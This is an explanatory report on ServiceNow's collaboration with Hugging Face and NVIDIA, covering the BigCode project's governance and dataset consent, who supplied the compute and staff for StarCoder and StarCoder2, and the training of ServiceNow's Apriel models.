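# ServiceNow's partnership with Hugging Face and NVIDIA in open AI development

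## Who are the three companies, and how was BigCode governed?

Since September 2022, the business-software company ServiceNow has built AI models for public release, first with Hugging Face, which runs the main website for sharing such models, and later also with the chipmaker NVIDIA. The best-known results are StarCoder and StarCoder2, language models that write code, and Apriel, a family of small reasoning models. BigCode, a research collaboration that ServiceNow and Hugging Face set up, produced the code models.

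ServiceNow sells subscriptions to cloud software that large organisations use to run internal work such as IT help desks, staff requests and customer service. Much of its research group came from Element AI, a Montreal company that Yoshua Bengio, Nicolas Chapados and others founded in 2016 to build AI products for business. ServiceNow agreed to buy Element AI in November 2020, chiefly for its researchers, and Chapados later co-wrote the StarCoder2 paper. Hugging Face hosts models and datasets, mostly free of charge, and earns money from paid accounts and from renting out computing power. NVIDIA sells the graphics processors (GPUs) that most AI developers use to train their models. Unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, none of the three earns its money mainly by selling access to its own frontier model.

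### What "open" can cover

A developer can publish a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training), its training data, the code behind both, or all three, and can attach a licence that limits their use. In the technical report *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2*, Lozhkov, Li and colleagues (2024) sort models by how much their developers released. OpenAI sold access to GPT-4 and disclosed nothing about its development. Meta released the weights of Code Llama but not the training data, so programmers could not find out whether the data included their work, and researchers could not check whether it included the test questions. The makers of OLMo, Pythia and BLOOM released data, training software and tests as well as weights.

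BigCode aimed for this last group, but its licence for StarCoder forbids certain uses. The Open Source Definition, the usual standard for software, doesn't allow limits on fields of use, so StarCoder is not open source by that standard. BigCode still published far more of StarCoder than most companies publish of the models they call open.

### From BigCode to Apriel

BigCode keeps a list of its own milestones up to May 2023. The later entries in this chronology show the partners regrouping.

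| Date | Release or event | Who |
|---|---|---|
| 26 September 2022 | Launch of BigCode | ServiceNow and Hugging Face |
| 27 October 2022 | The Stack, 3 terabytes of source code | BigCode |
| 22 December 2022 | SantaCoder, 1.1 billion parameters | BigCode |
| 4 May 2023 | StarCoder and StarCoderBase, 15.5 billion parameters | BigCode |
| February 2024 | The Stack v2 and StarCoder2 | BigCode with NVIDIA |
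| May 2025 | Apriel Nemotron 15B | ServiceNow with NVIDIA |
| 2026 | The Stack v3 | Hugging Face |

### Who decided

BigCode began with a conversation in Utrecht, where Harm de Vries of ServiceNow Research proposed to Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, that their companies jointly lead an open collaboration on code. De Vries was inspired by BigScience, a similar project that had produced the multilingual model BLOOM. *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (Hughes, de Vries et al., 2023) describes these origins and is the fullest public record of how the project ran. It is an insiders' account, since eight of its nine authors worked for the two host companies.

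The companies then signed a research collaboration agreement. It covered collecting and filtering code, training models with Megatron-LM (NVIDIA's software for spreading a training run over many processors), and building tests. The early target was a 12-billion-parameter model that would match Codex, the OpenAI model then available only as a paid service. ServiceNow's team had spent several months downloading and sorting GitHub repositories before the public launch.

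De Vries, for ServiceNow, and Leandro von Werra, for Hugging Face, led the steering committee. Their colleagues in the original core team were Sean Hughes, Denis Kocetkov and Raymond Li from ServiceNow, and Wolf, Loubna Ben Allal and Carlos Muñoz Ferrandis from Hugging Face. Joel Lamy-Poirier of ServiceNow joined later, as did Yacine Jernite and Armel Randy of Hugging Face.

If members of a working group disagreed, for example about whether to admit a certain licence into the dataset, they would first try to settle it among themselves. If they failed, the lead of the working group would run a discussion. If that also failed, the steering committee would hear further views and break the tie. Hughes and colleagues describe this process but report no dispute that went through it, so it is unclear how often the committee overruled anyone. They also give no rule for disagreements between the two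 co-leads.

Anyone with a professional research background and time to spare could apply, and by 4 May 2023 BigCode had 675 participants from 62 countries. They could join any working group and take part in its decisions. But the committee set the research strategy and publication goals, and new working groups needed its approval. "Open governance" seems to have meant that qualified researchers could join the work, while employees of two companies had the final say.

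### The rules on code, consent and release

At the launch, ServiceNow promised on its *BigCode* page that the dataset would contain only files from repositories with permissive licences, which let people copy, change and reuse code on few conditions. Copyleft licences also require them to pass on the same terms. Hughes and colleagues argue that programmers who choose an open licence usually want others to reuse their work. The first release did not quite meet the promise, because it included three licences that many regard as weakly copyleft. Five weeks later, in version 1.1, BigCode dropped those licences and, with help from legal specialists, expanded its list of accepted licences from 18 to 193.

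Hughes and colleagues write that they kept only licences without an attribution clause, because a code model cannot reliably credit the programmers it learned from. Yet the dataset's terms of use oblige downloaders to honour attribution clauses "when required". MIT and Apache 2.0, the two most familiar permissive licences, both require anyone who redistributes the code to keep the copyright notice. In practice, BigCode passed the duty of attribution on to its users and gave them a record of where each file came from and a search tool for checking a model's output against the training data.

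Most of these licences are older than code models, and Hughes and colleagues accept that a licence alone is weak evidence of consent. BigCode therefore let programmers have their code removed. In November 2022 it released a web tool, "Am I in The Stack", where a programmer enters a GitHub username to see which of that user's repositories are in the dataset. A link then opens a removal request on GitHub, which the project can check automatically because the username must match. BigCode stores valid requests so that the code also stays out of later versions. For the version that trained StarCoder, it accepted requests until 9 February 2023, fifteen weeks after The Stack was first released. By then 44 people had opted out.

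Personal data needed separate treatment because programmers often leave passwords and email addresses in public code. 1,399 crowd workers, recruited through the labelling company Toloka, marked such details in 12,000 code samples. BigCode used the results to train a detector, which reached an F1 score (a measure combining the share of secrets found with the share of detections that are correct) of 90%. The team then masked names, emails, passwords, keys and IP addresses in the copy of the data used for training. It did not clean the public dataset in the same way, and Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for The Stack* still carries a warning that emails and access keys may remain.

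The hosts chose the OpenRAIL-M licence for the models. It allows free use and sharing but forbids certain uses, such as generating malware. Anyone who passes on the model, or a modified version of it, must impose the same or similar restrictions and include documentation at least as good as the original. The hosts would probably struggle to enforce this against somebody who ignores it. Lozhkov and colleagues concede that the restrictions will not stop malicious users and that nobody can realistically recall weights after release.

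### What the developers objected to

Li (2023), a member of the core team, ended a slide deck with comments from the opt-out form. One programmer wrote, "It should be opt-in instead of opt-out." Others wanted payment for their code. Hughes and colleagues list further reasons for opting out: fear of legal liability if a model's output was traced back to the author, private data in the code, and a belief that the code was too poor to learn from.

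They contrast this with interviews and workshops with 50 people, held between January and March 2023. Most of those people felt neutral or positive about the use of their permissively licensed code, and none of the interviewees wanted to opt out. This is weak evidence about programmers in general, because the participants came from the Alan Turing Institute, a related research community and two events about open data, where one would expect to find supporters of the project. The figure of 44 is also weak evidence, since programmers had to know about The Stack before they could opt out.

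BigCode simplified the request procedure in March 2023 but kept opt-out as the rule. The reasoning is clearest in an argument on Hugging Face's website, under the heading *Opt-out form*. Clément Delangue, the company's chief executive, called The Stack a practical middle ground and more consensual than the usual practice of scraping GitHub in secret. He added that an opt-in dataset would be great too, and asked whether anyone would lead the work. When his opponent still objected, Delangue asked whether it was better for companies to train in secret with no opt-out. His opponent called this a false dichotomy because the project could simply have asked for permission. An opt-in dataset would presumably be far smaller, which may be why neither company built one.

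Two practical defects remained. Permissive licences let anyone copy code into another repository, so copies may remain after an author's request, as Hughes and colleagues admit. Also, only a repository's owner can ask for removal. In *Opt out of HuggingFace's "The Stack"*, a 2026 forum thread among developers of the Linux distribution NixOS, one contributor wanted their work removed but had no authority to file the request for the organisation. Another participant asked why anyone who minded such use would contribute under the MIT licence, which grants permission to use the software "without restriction". That is a good answer on permission, but it doesn't address the complaint about missing copyright notices.

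### The Stack v2 and code without a licence

BigCode admitted code with no licence to The Stack v2, and the same answer does not work for that code. For the first version, BigCode left out the roughly 81% of repositories in which its detector found no licence. For the second, Lozhkov and colleagues classed files as permissive, non-permissive or unlicensed, and kept the permissive and unlicensed ones. They explain that they excluded commercially licensed code because its authors did not intend commercial use, and copyleft code because they were unsure how that community felt about AI training and there was little of it anyway. They give no comparable reason for including unlicensed files.

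Including unlicensed code was a larger change than the report's brief treatment suggests. Under copyright law, code without a licence is by default all rights reserved. BigCode had originally based its case for consent on the author's choice of an open licence and the chance to opt out, and for unlicensed files only the opt-out remained. Before training StarCoder2, the team removed 1,561 repositories belonging to 91 users and organisations from a dataset about ten times the size of the first. The opt-out covered source code, issues and pull requests (proposed changes to code), but not the documentation and Stack Overflow posts that the team also used. In *Legal issue(s)*, a complaint posted on the dataset's page, one critic called the inclusion of unlicensed code an obvious copyright violation and rejected the idea that BigCode could pass its duty of attribution to downloaders. The thread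 contains no reply from the project.

BigCode also changed its source, taking the files from Software Heritage instead of crawling GitHub again. Software Heritage is a non-profit archive of the world's source code that began in 2016 with support from the French research institute Inria. Software Heritage (2023) set out its terms in an October 2023 statement on code models, which described public source code as a digital commons and gave principles for training on it. As von Werra summarises them, developers must release the resulting models openly and make the training data transparent, and the owners of code must be able to opt out. Software Heritage judged StarCoder2 fully in line with these principles.

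The archive also gained some control over access. BigCode published identifiers for the files rather than the files themselves. Under Hugging Face's *Terms of Use for The Stack v2*, anyone who wants the data in bulk needs an agreement with Software Heritage and Inria, and anyone who trains a model on it must follow the archive's principles. This gave an outside body a formal say over BigCode's main dataset, which the public documents do not show NVIDIA having.

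### Did NVIDIA have a vote?

No public document gives NVIDIA a role in governing BigCode. Hughes and colleagues name only ServiceNow and Hugging Face as leaders, though they wrote before StarCoder2 appeared. Lozhkov and colleagues, who included NVIDIA employees, wrote when NVIDIA was already a partner, but they still describe BigCode as "stewarded by ServiceNow and Hugging Face". BigCode's *Organization* page also names those two companies and does not mention NVIDIA.

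NVIDIA did sign a research collaboration agreement with ServiceNow and Hugging Face for StarCoder2. Lozhkov and colleagues say it enabled the training of all three model sizes and thank Jenny Hui of ServiceNow for her work on it, but they do not give its terms. The agreement may have given NVIDIA some say over schedules or methods for these training runs, but that would not amount to a seat on the committee.

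### BigCode now

BigCode's organisation page still assigns the steering committee to ServiceNow and Hugging Face, without naming individuals. The card for The Stack, which Hugging Face updated in 2026, lists de Vries and von Werra as curators, but other passages in the card date from October 2022, so the listing is poor evidence of who runs the project today.

BigCode has continued to release new work on a smaller scale. It released an instruction-following version of StarCoder2 in April 2024, the test suite BigCodeBench that June, and BigCodeArena, where people compare and vote on model-written programs, in October 2025. It has done less well at maintaining its dataset, The Stack. In BigCode's *Datasets*, the project planned to process removal requests every three months, depending on volume, and to stop distributing The Stack if it could no longer maintain it. Version 1.2 covered requests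 up to February 2023, and the next update, version 1.3, covers those made before 29 July 2026. People kept downloading the dataset in the meantime, and a commenter in the *Opt-out form* thread counted more than 1,700 requests on GitHub, the earliest apparently still unprocessed.

The Stack v3 is the clearest sign of a shift. According to *Fresh Data for Coding Models*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the new dataset comes from Hugging Face's own code research team, not from BigCode. Its training portion holds 15.9 terabytes of code from 173 million repositories, which the team crawled directly from GitHub up to August 2025. The dataset includes the files themselves, so users no longer have to fetch them from Software Heritage. Hugging Face lists itself as publisher, names five creators, including von Werra and Ben Allal, and thanks the BigCode community for its earlier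 work on filtering and governance. It has kept both the opt-out tool and the unlicensed files.

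## Who supplied the computing power, staff and money for the StarCoder models?

The main supplier of computing power changed with each generation of models. ServiceNow trained SantaCoder, BigCode's first model, on its own machines in late 2022. Hugging Face supplied the cluster for StarCoder in 2023, and NVIDIA did nearly two thirds of the training computation for StarCoder2. ServiceNow's largest contribution to StarCoder was probably the data. The companies have published how many GPU-hours most of these models took, but very few financial figures.

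A GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for one hour. BigCode's models ran on three successive generations of NVIDIA chips (the V100, A100 and H100). Each is much faster than the one before, so GPU-hours on different chips are not directly comparable.

### SantaCoder and StarCoder

SantaCoder was preparation for a larger model. *SantaCoder* (Ben Allal, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes how the team trained the model several times, changing one design choice or data filter each time. The most surprising result was that a model trained only on files from repositories with at least five GitHub stars did significantly worse. Users give stars to repositories they like, and earlier researchers had taken them as a sign of quality.

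Each experimental run for SantaCoder took 3.1 days on 96 V100s, or about 7,100 GPU-hours. The final model used twice as much compute. That matches the 14,284 GPU-hours Hughes and colleagues report for SantaCoder on ServiceNow's cluster in Montreal, so their figure seems to leave out the experiments. Ben Allal and colleagues describe comparisons that need seven runs, which probably took another 50,000 GPU-hours, more than three times the published figure.

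When BigCode launched in September 2022, it planned to train its large model on ServiceNow's in-house cluster too, but it trained StarCoderBase on a Hugging Face cluster of 512 A100s instead. Hughes and colleagues report the plan and the outcome but don't explain the change, and neither do Li, Ben Allal and colleagues (2023) in *StarCoder*. The training took 320,256 GPU-hours, or about 26 days with every chip running. Li and colleagues base their estimate of its carbon emissions on an Amazon data-centre region, so Hugging Face was probably renting the machines. To make StarCoder, the team trained StarCoderBase further on 35 billion tokens of Python, which added 3.5% to the training time, or roughly 11,000 GPU-hours.

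StarCoder met BigCode's original target of matching code-cushman-001, a version of OpenAI's Codex. HumanEval, then the most common test of code models, consists of 164 short Python problems. Each problem gives the model the first line of a function and a description of what it should do, and an answer counts only if the code passes a set of hidden tests. StarCoder solved 33.6% of the problems at the first attempt, compared with 33.5% for code-cushman-001. The earlier SantaCoder had solved 18.0%. OpenAI already sold a stronger model, code-davinci-002, which scored 45.9%.

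### Data, staff and money

ServiceNow collected the code for The Stack, using a large cluster of ordinary processors to copy 5.28 billion files from GitHub. Hughes and colleagues give the size of the raw data as 92 terabytes in one passage and 102 in another, without explaining the difference. The larger figure is for version 1.2, the version used to train StarCoder, so it may include material that BigCode added after the first release. The public dataset is 6.4 terabytes, about 6 or 7% of the raw data.

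The two hosts, ServiceNow and Hugging Face, together contributed the equivalent of six full-time employees for the length of the project. Hughes and colleagues do not divide this between the companies. StarCoder was released a little over seven months after the project launched, so the total would be between three and four person-years, or more if the estimate includes the earlier months of data collection.

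Hughes and colleagues estimate that volunteers gave at least as much time again. The estimate is rough because hundreds of participants put in very different amounts of work. Some of the volunteers' tasks are documented. Twelve community members marked personal details in 400 files for SantaCoder, and eighteen checked samples of 300 file types to remove poor data for StarCoder. For StarCoder2, fifteen people checked about 1,000 more file types and excluded 130.

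ServiceNow's *BigCode, from research to product* repeated the figure of six employees in 2024. By then the project had more than 1,200 members and had released StarCoder2, so the company probably carried the number over from the year before. The figure covers only the host institutions, so there is no public estimate of NVIDIA's staff time on StarCoder2.

Only two cash amounts are public. Hugging Face paid $39,000 to the crowd workers who labelled personal data for StarCoder, or about $3.25 for each of the 12,000 files, and Toloka waived its fees. ServiceNow spent about $6,000 on a venue and hospitality for a community meetup in New Orleans during NeurIPS, a large AI conference.

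These sums show little about who paid for the project. Neither company has published what it spent on computing, but at an assumed price of $2 per A100-hour, the computing for StarCoderBase alone would have cost about $640,000. Salaries would probably add several hundred thousand dollars.

### StarCoder2

Each of the three partners trained one StarCoder2 model. According to their joint press release of February 2024, ServiceNow trained the model with 3 billion parameters, Hugging Face the one with 7 billion and NVIDIA the one with 15 billion. Each company used its own training software: Fast-LLM at ServiceNow, nanotron at Hugging Face and NeMo at NVIDIA. The two hosts, ServiceNow and Hugging Face, remained responsible for the data. NVIDIA credits them in its catalogue entry, *StarCoder2-15B*, with preparing and curating the datasets for the model it trained.

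Lozhkov and colleagues report 97,120 A100-hours for the 3B model and 145,152 H100-hours for the 7B. For the 15B, they said they would soon add estimates to the paper. When the paper's public listing was archived in January 2026, it still showed only the original version of 29 February 2024.

The model cards, short descriptions published with the downloads, supply some of the missing hardware details. BigCode's *StarCoder2* card for the 3B model lists 160 A100s. The 7B card lists 432 H100s, which matches the reported GPU-hours exactly if the training ran for 14 days. The card for the largest model, 15B, is also titled *StarCoder2* and lists 1,024 H100s in NVIDIA's Eos supercomputer but no GPU-hours. If NVIDIA used its chips as efficiently as Hugging Face did, the 15B model would have needed about 360,000 H100-hours, or 15 days on that many chips.

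A fairer comparison across chips is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. During training, each parameter takes part in about two operations per token when the model makes its prediction and about four when the software works out how to correct it. Training compute is therefore roughly 6 × parameters × tokens. The 15B model saw 4.1 trillion tokens in its main training and another 0.2 trillion in a second stage that taught it to handle longer inputs, so its total is

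6 × (15 × 10⁹) × (4.3 × 10¹²) = 3.87 × 10²³ FLOP.

| Model | Trained by | GPUs | Reported GPU-hours | Estimated FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder | BigCode, on ServiceNow's cluster | 96 V100 | 14,284 | 1.6 × 10²¹ |
| StarCoderBase | BigCode, on Hugging Face's cluster | 512 A100 | 320,256 | 9.3 × 10²² |
| StarCoder2-3B | ServiceNow | 160 A100 | 97,120 | 5.94 × 10²² |
| StarCoder2-7B | Hugging Face | 432 H100 | 145,152 | 1.55 × 10²³ |
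| StarCoder2-15B | NVIDIA | 1,024 H100 | not published | 3.87 × 10²³ |

The FLOP column uses the same formula throughout. Ben Allal and colleagues give a figure for SantaCoder that is about a third higher than the one in the column. For StarCoder2, the GPU-hours cover only the main training, while the FLOP figure also includes the second stage.

Training the three StarCoder2 models took about 6.0 × 10²³ FLOP. ServiceNow's model accounts for about 10% of this, Hugging Face's for 26% and NVIDIA's for 64%. NVIDIA's 15B model alone took roughly four times the compute of StarCoderBase. Its memory requirement suggests that it has about 16 billion parameters, which would raise NVIDIA's share by only one or two percentage points.

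These shares measure training compute and nothing else. They leave out data preparation, trial runs, testing and everybody's working time.

The company that trained a model may not have owned the machines it used. Lozhkov and colleagues describe the infrastructure for the 3B model as "provided by ServiceNow", but in its own *StarCoder 2*, ServiceNow says it ran the training on NVIDIA's DGX cloud service. The emissions data support this, because the electricity used to train the 3B model produced about 13 times as much carbon per kilowatt-hour as the Montreal supply that powered SantaCoder. So NVIDIA's machines probably did about three quarters of the training computation for StarCoder2. ServiceNow does not say what it paid to use them or whether NVIDIA offered a discount.

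ServiceNow clearly contributed the training software, Fast-LLM, and the people to run it. It describes the 3B model as the first large-scale use of Fast-LLM, with each A100 processing 10,000 tokens per second. The published GPU-hours work out to an average of about 8,900, which is reasonably close. ServiceNow also says Fast-LLM cut training time by 20% compared with other frameworks, but it doesn't name them or describe a test.

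### Who got the credit?

The StarCoder2 paper has 66 authors, of whom 12 listed Hugging Face as their affiliation, 10 ServiceNow and 4 NVIDIA. The other 40, about 61%, came from universities or other companies, or worked independently.

| | Share of training compute | Share of authors |
|---|---|---|
| ServiceNow | 10% | 15% |
| Hugging Face | 26% | 18% |
| NVIDIA | 64% | 6% |
| Everyone else | 0% | 61% |

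The two corresponding authors, who answer questions about the paper, were BigCode's leaders, de Vries and von Werra. Neither worked for NVIDIA.

The difference in author numbers is too large to be explained by how authors are counted. The measure is crude, though, because someone who spent a few days on one dataset counts the same as someone who worked on the project for a year. A training run on 1,024 GPUs may need only a handful of engineers, whereas collecting, cleaning and testing on data from 619 programming languages takes many people. NVIDIA seems to have contributed mostly machines and software, while the two hosts and the volunteers did most of the intellectual work on the dataset and the tests.

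### How good were the models?

StarCoder2 was good but uneven by the standards of early 2024. Lozhkov and colleagues tested the models on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python problems.

| Model | HumanEval (% solved) | MBPP (% solved) |
|---|---|---|
| StarCoderBase-15B (2023) | 29.3 | 50.6 |
| StarCoder2-3B | 31.7 | 57.4 |
| StarCoder2-7B | 35.4 | 54.4 |
| StarCoder2-15B | 46.3 | 66.2 |
| DeepSeekCoder-6.7B | 47.6 | 70.2 |
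| CodeLlama-34B | 48.2 | 65.4 |
| DeepSeekCoder-33B | 54.3 | 73.2 |

ServiceNow's 3B model did best for its size. It beat StarCoderBase, a model five times as large and only nine months older, despite using less than two thirds as much training compute.

Hugging Face's 7B model was the disappointment. It used 2.6 times as much compute as the 3B but scored less than four points higher on HumanEval and did worse on MBPP. It also fell behind the 3B on Go and Ruby when Lozhkov and colleagues translated the HumanEval problems into other programming languages. They write that they do not know why. The partners' division of the work would have made the cause hard to find, because the 7B differed from the 3B in training software and chips as well as size. Its data also included mathematical web pages, Wikipedia and scientific papers that the 3B was not trained on.

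NVIDIA's 15B model was clearly the strongest of the three, despite a mistake in its training. A bug in reading the configuration file gave the wrong value to a setting that affects how the model represents the order of tokens. The value was 10,000, while the smaller models used 100,000. Training also ended after 1 million steps instead of the planned 1.1 million. Lozhkov and colleagues don't say who introduced the bug, why training stopped early or how much either problem reduced performance.

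"StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2" calls StarCoder2-15B the best large model "by a significant margin", but this depends on how the paper groups models by size. It compares StarCoder2-15B mainly with models of 13 to 15 billion parameters, such as Meta's CodeLlama-13B, which scored 37.8 on HumanEval. DeepSeekCoder-6.7B, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is less than half the size of StarCoder2-15B and beat it on both tests in the table. StarCoder2-15B did better on DS-1000, a set of 1,000 data-science problems that require common Python libraries, with 33.8% against 28.9%. It also beat the much larger DeepSeekCoder-33B in some less common languages, including Lua and Perl.

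### What did ServiceNow gain?

ServiceNow used the first StarCoder commercially before StarCoder2 came out. It further trained the 15-billion-parameter model on its own workflow data and scripting guidelines, and by early 2024 it had three products based on the StarCoder family. One turns a plain-language request into a script for ServiceNow's platform, another turns a request into an automated workflow, and the third summarises support cases and chats. All three are part of Now Assist, the company's set of generative AI features for customers.

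BigCode's licence restrictions also apply to these products. On the model card for the workflow model, ServiceNow tells developers not to use the model for malware or anything else the StarCoder terms prohibit. It also warns that some personal data and malicious code may have remained in the original training data.

ServiceNow had no exclusive right to StarCoder. VMware adapted the model to its own coding style, and Hugging Face built a chat assistant from it, on the same free terms. But ServiceNow had a team that had helped build the model and a large store of workflow data that its rivals lacked. These advantages probably made the investment worthwhile even though competitors could download the same weights, but the company has not published figures that would show whether they did.

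On a call with investors on 24 January 2024, ServiceNow's finance chief, Gina Mastantuono, said that generative AI had added more new contract value in its first full quarter than any earlier product family (Insider Monkey, *ServiceNow, Inc. (NYSE:NOW) Q4 2023 Earnings Call Transcript January 24, 2024*, 2024). She gave no amount and did not separate the StarCoder-based features from the rest, so her statement at most suggests that those features contributed to sales.

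The company's best-known claim about the benefits comes from the same call, when chief executive Bill McDermott told investors that ServiceNow's developers had been using the text-to-code tool for several months and that it "has increased our developer innovation speed by 52%". He did not define innovation speed, or say how many developers the company had measured or what it had compared them with. The investor Tunguz pointed out at the time that the phrase could mean lines of code written or features shipped.

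Later versions of the claim sound firmer. A month after the call, Lozhkov and colleagues, ten of whom worked for ServiceNow, cited it as a 52% increase in "developer productivity". In its 2024 account of BigCode, ServiceNow credited both the text-to-code and text-to-workflow models with a 52% boost to productivity and speed of innovation, although McDermott, the chief executive, had attributed the number to text-to-code alone. Neither text adds data or describes a method. The tool may well have helped ServiceNow's programmers, but the evidence for the 52% figure is still a single sentence McDermott said to investors.

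## What do NVIDIA and Hugging Face contribute to ServiceNow's Apriel models?

ServiceNow's staff design and train the Apriel models. NVIDIA has supplied data, advice and rented computing power for some of them. Hugging Face hosts the models for download and maintains software for running them. The three companies worked together more closely on StarCoder2, for which each trained one model.

ServiceNow released the first Apriel model, Apriel 5B, in spring 2025. The AI Economy's *ServiceNow Debuts Apriel, a Compact AI Model for Enterprise Use* traces the name to the month of April and the Latin *aperire*, "to open". ServiceNow's *Apriel 5B* describes two versions, a base model for others to adapt and one that follows instructions, both published under the MIT licence. ServiceNow pretrained this model itself on 4.5 trillion tokens, which took about 91,000 H100-hours according to its *Apriel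 5B Base* (2025). The 15-billion-parameter models that followed started from weights that the French company Mistral AI had trained and released.

| Model | Released | Starting model | Training hardware | Known contribution from NVIDIA, besides making the chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apriel 5B | Spring 2025 | None | 480 H100s | None known |
| Apriel Nemotron 15B | May 2025 | Mistral Nemo 12B | DGX Cloud, number of chips unpublished | Computing, data, advice, possibly software |
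| Apriel-1.5-15B-Thinker | September 2025 | Pixtral 12B | 640 H100s, supplier not named | None known |
| Apriel-1.6-15B-Thinker | December 2025 | Pixtral 12B or Apriel-1.5 | GB200s on DGX Cloud | Computing, data |
| Super Apriel | April 2026 | Apriel-1.6 | Up to 192 H100s, supplier not named | None known |

### How ServiceNow trained Apriel Nemotron 15B

ServiceNow wanted a model that could work through multi-step problems but fit on one high-end GPU, because some businesses run AI on their own premises. *Apriel-Nemotron-15B-Thinker* (Radhakrishna, Parikh and colleagues, 2025) describes the model's four training stages.

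ServiceNow began with Mistral Nemo, a 12-billion-parameter model that Mistral had built with NVIDIA in 2024. It duplicated some of the model's middle layers, raising the parameter count to 15 billion. A model performs worse immediately after this kind of change, so ServiceNow trained the enlarged version on 100 billion tokens. Half of these came from an existing open dataset, which substituted for Mistral's unpublished training data and helped preserve what the model had already learned. The rest included web pages, technical writing, mathematics and code. During this stage, the model's score on the HumanEval programming test rose from about 30% to 42%.

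The second stage was another 68 billion tokens of pretraining, of which 60% were worked reasoning and 25% were shorter step-by-step answers. It raised the model's average on 13 general tests only from 57.3 to 58.1, but it made later fine-tuning much more effective. The team fine-tuned the versions from before and after this stage on the same 15,000 reasoning examples, then tested both on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. The earlier version scored 16% and the later one 58%.

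In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate about a million answers with the reasoning written out. Some tasks interfered with each other when taught together, so the team trained a balanced version, trained another on 200,000 mostly mathematical examples, and averaged the two versions' weights.

In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model generated eight answers to each prompt, and software scored them by fixed rules, such as whether a program passed its tests. Training then made the higher-scoring answers more likely. The prompts covered mathematics, coding, instruction-following and the use of software tools. From roughly 100,000 mathematics problems, the team kept 18,000 that the model had solved at least once but got wrong at least three times in eight attempts. Finally, the team averaged three versions of the model from different points in training.

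Neither company has published the GPU-hours, but the token counts allow an estimate for the first two stages:

6 × (15 × 10⁹) × (168 × 10⁹) = 1.5 × 10²² FLOP.

That is about 4% of the compute NVIDIA used for StarCoder2-15B. At the speed ServiceNow achieved with Apriel 5B, it would take roughly 11,000 H100-hours, or about $30,000 at an assumed $3 an hour. Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and discarded experiments could easily have cost more. Still, most of the computation behind Apriel Nemotron probably went into Mistral Nemo before ServiceNow started.

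Radhakrishna, Parikh and colleagues write that Apriel Nemotron "matches or exceeds the performance of its 32-billion parameter counterparts", but their own figures are more mixed. QwQ-32B, from Alibaba's Qwen team, beat it on six of seven academic tests, including the 2024 AIME (81.3% against 73.3%) and the coding test LiveCodeBench (65.9% against 54.6%). Apriel Nemotron did better on four of seven business-oriented tests, one of which is ServiceNow's private benchmark. This was a strong result in mid-2025 for a model less than half the size that also used far fewer tokens to reach its answers.

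### Did NVIDIA help develop it?

NVIDIA announced the model as "built in partnership" with ServiceNow. *Your Service Teams Just Got a New Coworker* (Lee, 2025) lists NVIDIA's contributions: its NeMo software, its open Llama Nemotron Post-Training Dataset, and its DGX Cloud service, which in this case ran in Amazon's data centres.

The data and advice are the best-documented contribution, because the recipients describe their value. Radhakrishna, Parikh and colleagues thank NVIDIA researchers for sharing "detailed insights and data from their work in building reasoners". They say this greatly accelerated the research, and they put "Nemotron" in the model's name to recognise it. They don't say in the report what the advice was, or how much of the training mix came from NVIDIA. The advice may have been worth more than the dataset Lee names, which is public and which ServiceNow could have used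 without any partnership.

Both companies say ServiceNow trained the model on DGX Cloud. Neither says how many chips ServiceNow used or whether it paid the normal price.

The evidence on NeMo is weaker. The technical report does not mention it, and ServiceNow's *The Apriel model family* instead credits the company's own Fast-LLM for pretraining and PipelineRL for reinforcement learning. It also says that "owning our training stack end to end" lets ServiceNow work "without external dependencies". The accounts need not conflict, because NeMo also includes tools for preparing data and testing models, some of which ServiceNow may have used.

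The report lists 35 contributors under ServiceNow's name and none from NVIDIA. One of the 35, Raymond Li, worked on post-training and had earlier been on BigCode's core team. "Partnership" is therefore a fair word for the help ServiceNow received, but calling NVIDIA a co-developer, as it was for StarCoder2, would be misleading.

### The model inside ServiceNow's products

ServiceNow says Apriel Nemotron 15B is in production and powers its Now LLM services. However, ServiceNow's *Small Language Model (SLM) Model Card* (2025) lists Apriel 13B as the model powering Now Assist from September 2025.

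Apriel 13B and the public model both began as Mistral Nemo and went through the same two training stages of 100 billion and 68 billion tokens, but ServiceNow added fewer layers to Apriel 13B. It then fine-tuned Apriel 13B on about 2.7 million examples, including synthetic support cases and tasks from its own workflow software. The model card lists the Apache 2.0 licence but gives ServiceNow's platform as the only means of distribution. Customers may therefore be using a model similar to the public one, with extra training for ServiceNow's tasks.

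This specialisation brought Apriel 13B close to a commercial competitor, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini, on ServiceNow's own tasks. It scored 0.942 out of 1 on summarising support cases and chats and drafting notes and articles from them, compared with 0.963 for GPT-4.1 Mini. It was much weaker on MultiChallenge, a test of long conversations, scoring 16.1 against 33.7.

### Apriel-1.5 and 1.6

For Apriel-1.5-15B-Thinker, ServiceNow switched to Pixtral 12B, a Mistral model that accepts images as well as text. Radhakrishna, Tiwari and colleagues describe in *Apriel-1.5-15B-Thinker* (2025) how they increased Pixtral's text layers from 40 to 48, pretrained the model further on text and images, and fine-tuned it on millions of written-out solutions. They skipped reinforcement learning, partly because they lacked the computing power.

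NVIDIA does not appear among the contributors or in the acknowledgements. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b has a clearer role, since it wrote the solutions that the student model learned from. The team compared it with DeepSeek-R1, found that the choice made little difference to the student, and picked gpt-oss-120b because it was cheaper to run.

The model card for ServiceNow's Apriel 1.5 15b Thinker lists 640 NVIDIA H100 GPUs used for seven days, or 107,520 GPU-hours if every GPU ran throughout. It lists Fast-LLM as the training software but not who supplied the hardware.

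Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, gave Apriel-1.5 a score of 52 on its Intelligence Index, which combines ten tests. DeepSeek-R1-0528, a far larger model, also scored 52, and gpt-oss-120b scored 58. Despite matching DeepSeek-R1 overall, Apriel-1.5 was much weaker with long documents, scoring 20% on that test compared with 55% for DeepSeek-R1. Radhakrishna, Tiwari and colleagues say that they put performance first and did not pursue safety measures in the same depth.

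NVIDIA also contributed to Apriel-1.6-15B-Thinker. ServiceNow's *Apriel-1.6-15b-Thinker* (2025) reports that the company trained the model on DGX Cloud with GB200 chips, a newer generation than the H100, and that NVIDIA's Nemotron datasets made up 15% of the text for the stage that adds layers. That is the only published share for NVIDIA data in any Apriel model, and the share across all training stages could be quite different.

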